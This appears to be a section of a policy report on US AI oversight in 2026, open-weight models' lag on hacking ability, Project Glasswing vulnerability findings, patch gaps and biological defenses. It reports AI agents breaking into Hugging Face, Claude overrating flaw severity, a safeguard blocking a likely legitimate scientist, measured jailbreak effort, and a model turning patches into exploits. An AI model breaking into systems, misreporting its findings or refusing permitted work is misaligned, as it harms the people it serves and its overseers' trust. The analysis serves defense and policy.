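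### What moves regulators now

Incidents have had the most visible effect, though it is easy to overstate. The White House completed its framework weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the two events together. But the June order had set the 1 August deadline before anyone knew about the break-in. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that people expected the framework to copy evaluations already under way. The break-in may have hardened officials' views, but it doesn't explain the framework's timing. Mythos in April and the Amazon report in June are clearer cases of an alarm leading to a control.

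Industry lobbying has made controls milder without preventing them. People disagree about how much it achieved in May. CSIS saw the final order as a victory for those who want AI to develop quickly, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a page on the forum LessWrong, says the order was almost identical to the leaked draft except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Both assessments can be true, because the shorter period saved companies up to two months per model, while the classified test and the review process survived. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the test and the process as the scaffolding that a mandatory system would need.

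Rivalry with China is a reason both for and against restrictions. Officials worry that foreign hackers will use American models, which is a reason to restrict access to those models. The June letter expressed concern that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead, and Stan notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was offering GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was unavailable. Swire adds that the United States is less safe if its allies' banks and power companies can't use the best tools to find their own weaknesses. The objection based on rivalry is strongest for restrictions that apply only to American companies and last for months. It is weaker for a short review, or for a ban on something that no customer needs.

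The midterm elections will probably affect congressional oversight of AI sooner than legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Congress can demand the secret framework without his signature, so the framework may be published before any new law passes. Members have several bills to choose from. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits and security tests of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and the Center for American Progress lists a Frontier Act and an AI Kill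 Switch Act as early attempts.

The public mood may matter less than the election results suggest. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those that favored safety rules did well, so politicians have less reason than before to fear the industry's money.

Some company leaders now want more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. He would let the government block risky training, and he wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Most of these measures impose duties on developers, but blocking a training run would prevent anyone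 from using the resulting model.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The proposals are aimed at frontier labs, so they would spare most small developers but burden a newcomer just as it began to catch up.

The existing framework has much the same problem, because large companies attended the White House meetings while open-source developers and many smaller firms had to guess at the rules. With a published statute and a clear threshold, newcomers would at least know what to expect, and Congress could set an expiry date. The voluntary review has no expiry date, so it can continue without a vote, and a future president could tighten it as quietly as this one created it.

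## Defenses: whether they mature before the capability spreads

The White House's review can delay a closed model by 30 days, but open-weight models eventually catch up. Restrictions can then end safely only if defenses have improved faster than the capability has spread. Researchers have roughly measured both speeds for cybersecurity, but they have much less data for biology.

### How far behind open-weight models are

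The usual way to measure the lag is to find out when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

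Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combined several hacking benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months since January according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

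Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private benchmarks probably give the better estimate, because developers can train for a public test, even by accident.

A lag measured while ability was growing steadily may not hold after a sudden jump. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If the lag is between four and ten months, an open-weight equivalent should appear between August 2026 and February 2027.

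In July, open-weight models still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none, though Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. By August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The ability to find flaws therefore seems to spread sooner than the ability to exploit them, which fits Anthropic's decision in September to unblock only flaw-finding.

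### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. This lets smaller developers build what only the leading developers could build recently. Meanwhile, the leading developers can use the same methods with bigger budgets to reach new capabilities.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose every developer knows the same methods, budgets stay fixed, and ability depends only on how much useful computing the budget buys.

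*Lag in years* = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(factor by which costs fall each year)

If costs fall to a tenth each year, as Ball expects, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be one year behind, and one with half the budget would be less than four months behind. If costs fell to a hundredth each year, both lags would halve, but the leader would still reach every new capability first. Faster progress would give defenders more capabilities to prepare for and less time for each.

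In practice, leading developers keep some methods secret, which lengthens the lag, and competitors distill their models, which shortens it.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $15 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Attackers who wait for an open-weight model therefore also pay less per task.

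### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different defense for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the rest probably came from better programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also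 describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it may have kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking.

Even the missing 9.5 percentage points may not hinder attackers much, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts would matter more if other developers made them too, but Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot's decision is still evidence that a developer of open-weight models will accept a slightly weaker product to limit misuse, though it shows that such cuts remove little hacking ability.

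### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners with early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

There is more public data on open-source programs, which Anthropic scanned itself. The table compares Anthropic's figures for May with those it published in November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the May figures at the time.

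| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are duplicates or false alarms.

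The slowest steps depend on people. Outside security firms check some of the candidate flaws before Anthropic reports them, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos.

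Critics doubt that the project has achieved much. In May the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to check its claims (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, also looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of them and confirmed six, all of low severity.

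Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even if Claude overrated the candidates by that much, thousands of them are probably still serious flaws.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding, and it concludes that the danger is exaggerated. But maintainers often wait until they have a patch before publishing a vulnerability, so the low number might also mean that early patches worked.

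### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

The Firefox browser is a good test of whether intensive scanning can exhaust a program's flaws. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in February 2026. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

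They may be right, but these figures don't show it yet. A large jump in fixes after a better model arrives means that earlier searches missed a lot, and the next model might reveal as much again. The number of fixes in other heavily used software shows no obvious decline. CESNET's November bulletin, *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists fixes for 204 vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser and 318 in products from the software company Atlassian. Android's updates that month fixed more than 200, according to Arghire (2026) in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*.

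The number of flaws that two searches both find would be better evidence of how many remain than the total found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for software if two teams search the same version independently.

*Total flaws* ≈ (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) ÷ flaws found by both

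If one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists, the program has about 500. The teams have found 290 of them, leaving about 210. This estimate will be too low if both teams use similar models, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws.

VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and it treats the increase as a failure. The increase could instead be an early sign that the supply of easily found flaws is limited, or Anthropic may just have started recording duplicates more carefully.

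### Installing patches and replacing old systems

A security fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), but this protects users less if a model can work out the flaw from the new code.

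Hiding the source code doesn't prevent this either. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model built eight complete attacks.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. If users then needed 45 days to install the patch, the whole process would take about two months, which is shorter than every estimate of the open-weight lag. But the two-week average can include only patched flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still unpatched. Many users also take longer than 45 days to install a patch.

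Old systems are a separate problem. A browser can update itself, but a hospital may have a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches, or one that staff can't switch off long enough to test an update. Better tools for finding flaws don't help these owners much, and attackers can use the same tools against them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety researcher Henry Papadatos notes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hospitals can disconnect old machines from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep better records of network activity. These measures work even when no patch exists, but each hospital has to pay for and implement them.

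Defenses were visibly strained in October 2026, when so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the number of known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He thinks the surge could mean that more people are working to repair the internet, which would be good in the long run.

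In cybersecurity, defenses for browsers and large cloud services are probably ahead of the spread of AI capabilities, because their owners can fix and update them quickly. Defenses for old equipment and programs maintained by volunteers are probably behind. To settle this, researchers could take a random sample of systems each month, with their owners' permission, and measure what share remain vulnerable to attacks that the best open-weight model can carry out. If that share falls steadily despite new model releases, defenses are improving faster than attack capabilities are spreading. Separate results for hospitals, water utilities and small firms would matter more than the average.

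### What attackers attempt

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, work by spyware vendors, and nine influence campaigns that used networks of fake social media accounts (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The company also blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system.

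A person who applies for a research grant is unlikely to be a terrorist, and Anthropic acknowledges that such research could lead to vaccines and treatments. The safeguard may have stopped a legitimate scientist whose project was still dangerous, so a count of blocked biology requests is a poor measure of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Only one of the cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have found older models good enough, or the stronger safeguards may have deterred them. Fable had also been available to the public for only about two months of the period. If older models are good enough for most crime, restrictions on the newest ones will prevent little of it, and the spread of open-weight models matters more.

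Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded. Police and companies that investigate break-ins could fill part of this gap by recording which model an attacker used whenever they can identify it.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Safeguards on hosted models have improved quickly, at least for biology. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

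Seven hours of work is not much for a skilled team, but it would probably stop most people without the skill. The company can also fix a model it hosts once it learns of an attack, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report in June. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, and a result for biology is weak evidence about hacking, where harmless and harmful requests look more alike.

Safeguards on open-weight models have shown no comparable improvement. AISI reports that they barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. Better safeguards on a hosted model therefore delay access to a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. If that takes six months, a safeguard that would last ten years against a determined attacker is worth little more against that attacker than one that would last six months. The longer-lasting one could still stop people who never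 look for another model.

Government testers could track this by reporting how many hours a team of fixed size needs to defeat each major model's safeguards, with separate figures for biology and hacking. They could publish these figures without revealing the methods the team used.

### Biological defenses

AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities. If biology follows the general pattern, open-weight models will match today's closed ones within months, while biological defenses usually take years to build. Anthropic said its 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous research, but it no longer makes that claim about its newest models.

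DNA synthesis screening is the defense most like software. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins in ways that some screening programs missed. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The software could improve within months, but wider coverage depends on law. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. The 2024 US framework applied only to purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

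Earlier detection would give every other defense more time. Health agencies already look for pathogens in sewage and in samples from air travelers, but most sewage programs test for a list of known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar germ, though it costs more and requires someone to recognize a faint signal. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier will have infected about a fifth as many people.

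Vaccines show most clearly why biology is slower. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first human trial began in March, but Britain did not authorize the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. AI could make the design better, but design was already the fastest step. Volunteers' immune systems need weeks to respond, a trial must wait until enough people have been exposed to the disease, and factories must produce billions of doses. Governments have endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Yet in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers can design fastest.

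A software company can send a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but biological defenses need laboratories, supplies and trained staff, and governments have to pay for them even in years without an outbreak. Some defenses, such as the masks that Toner would stockpile or better air filters in public buildings, can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen will be. These depend more on money than on the speed of research, so governments could have them in place within a few years if they chose to.

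Biological defenses are therefore probably lagging behind the spread of AI models, but they may be keeping up with the spread of the ability to make a weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

Researchers could estimate how much time remains by testing how much each major open-weight model helps novice volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks. Governments could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and publish the share the suppliers stop. They could also hold drills to measure how many days a laboratory takes to detect a harmless marker in sewage. If novices with a model still do no better than those without one, defenders have more time than the software lag suggests. If the novices improve sharply while suppliers keep filling the test orders, the capability is spreading faster than the defenses.
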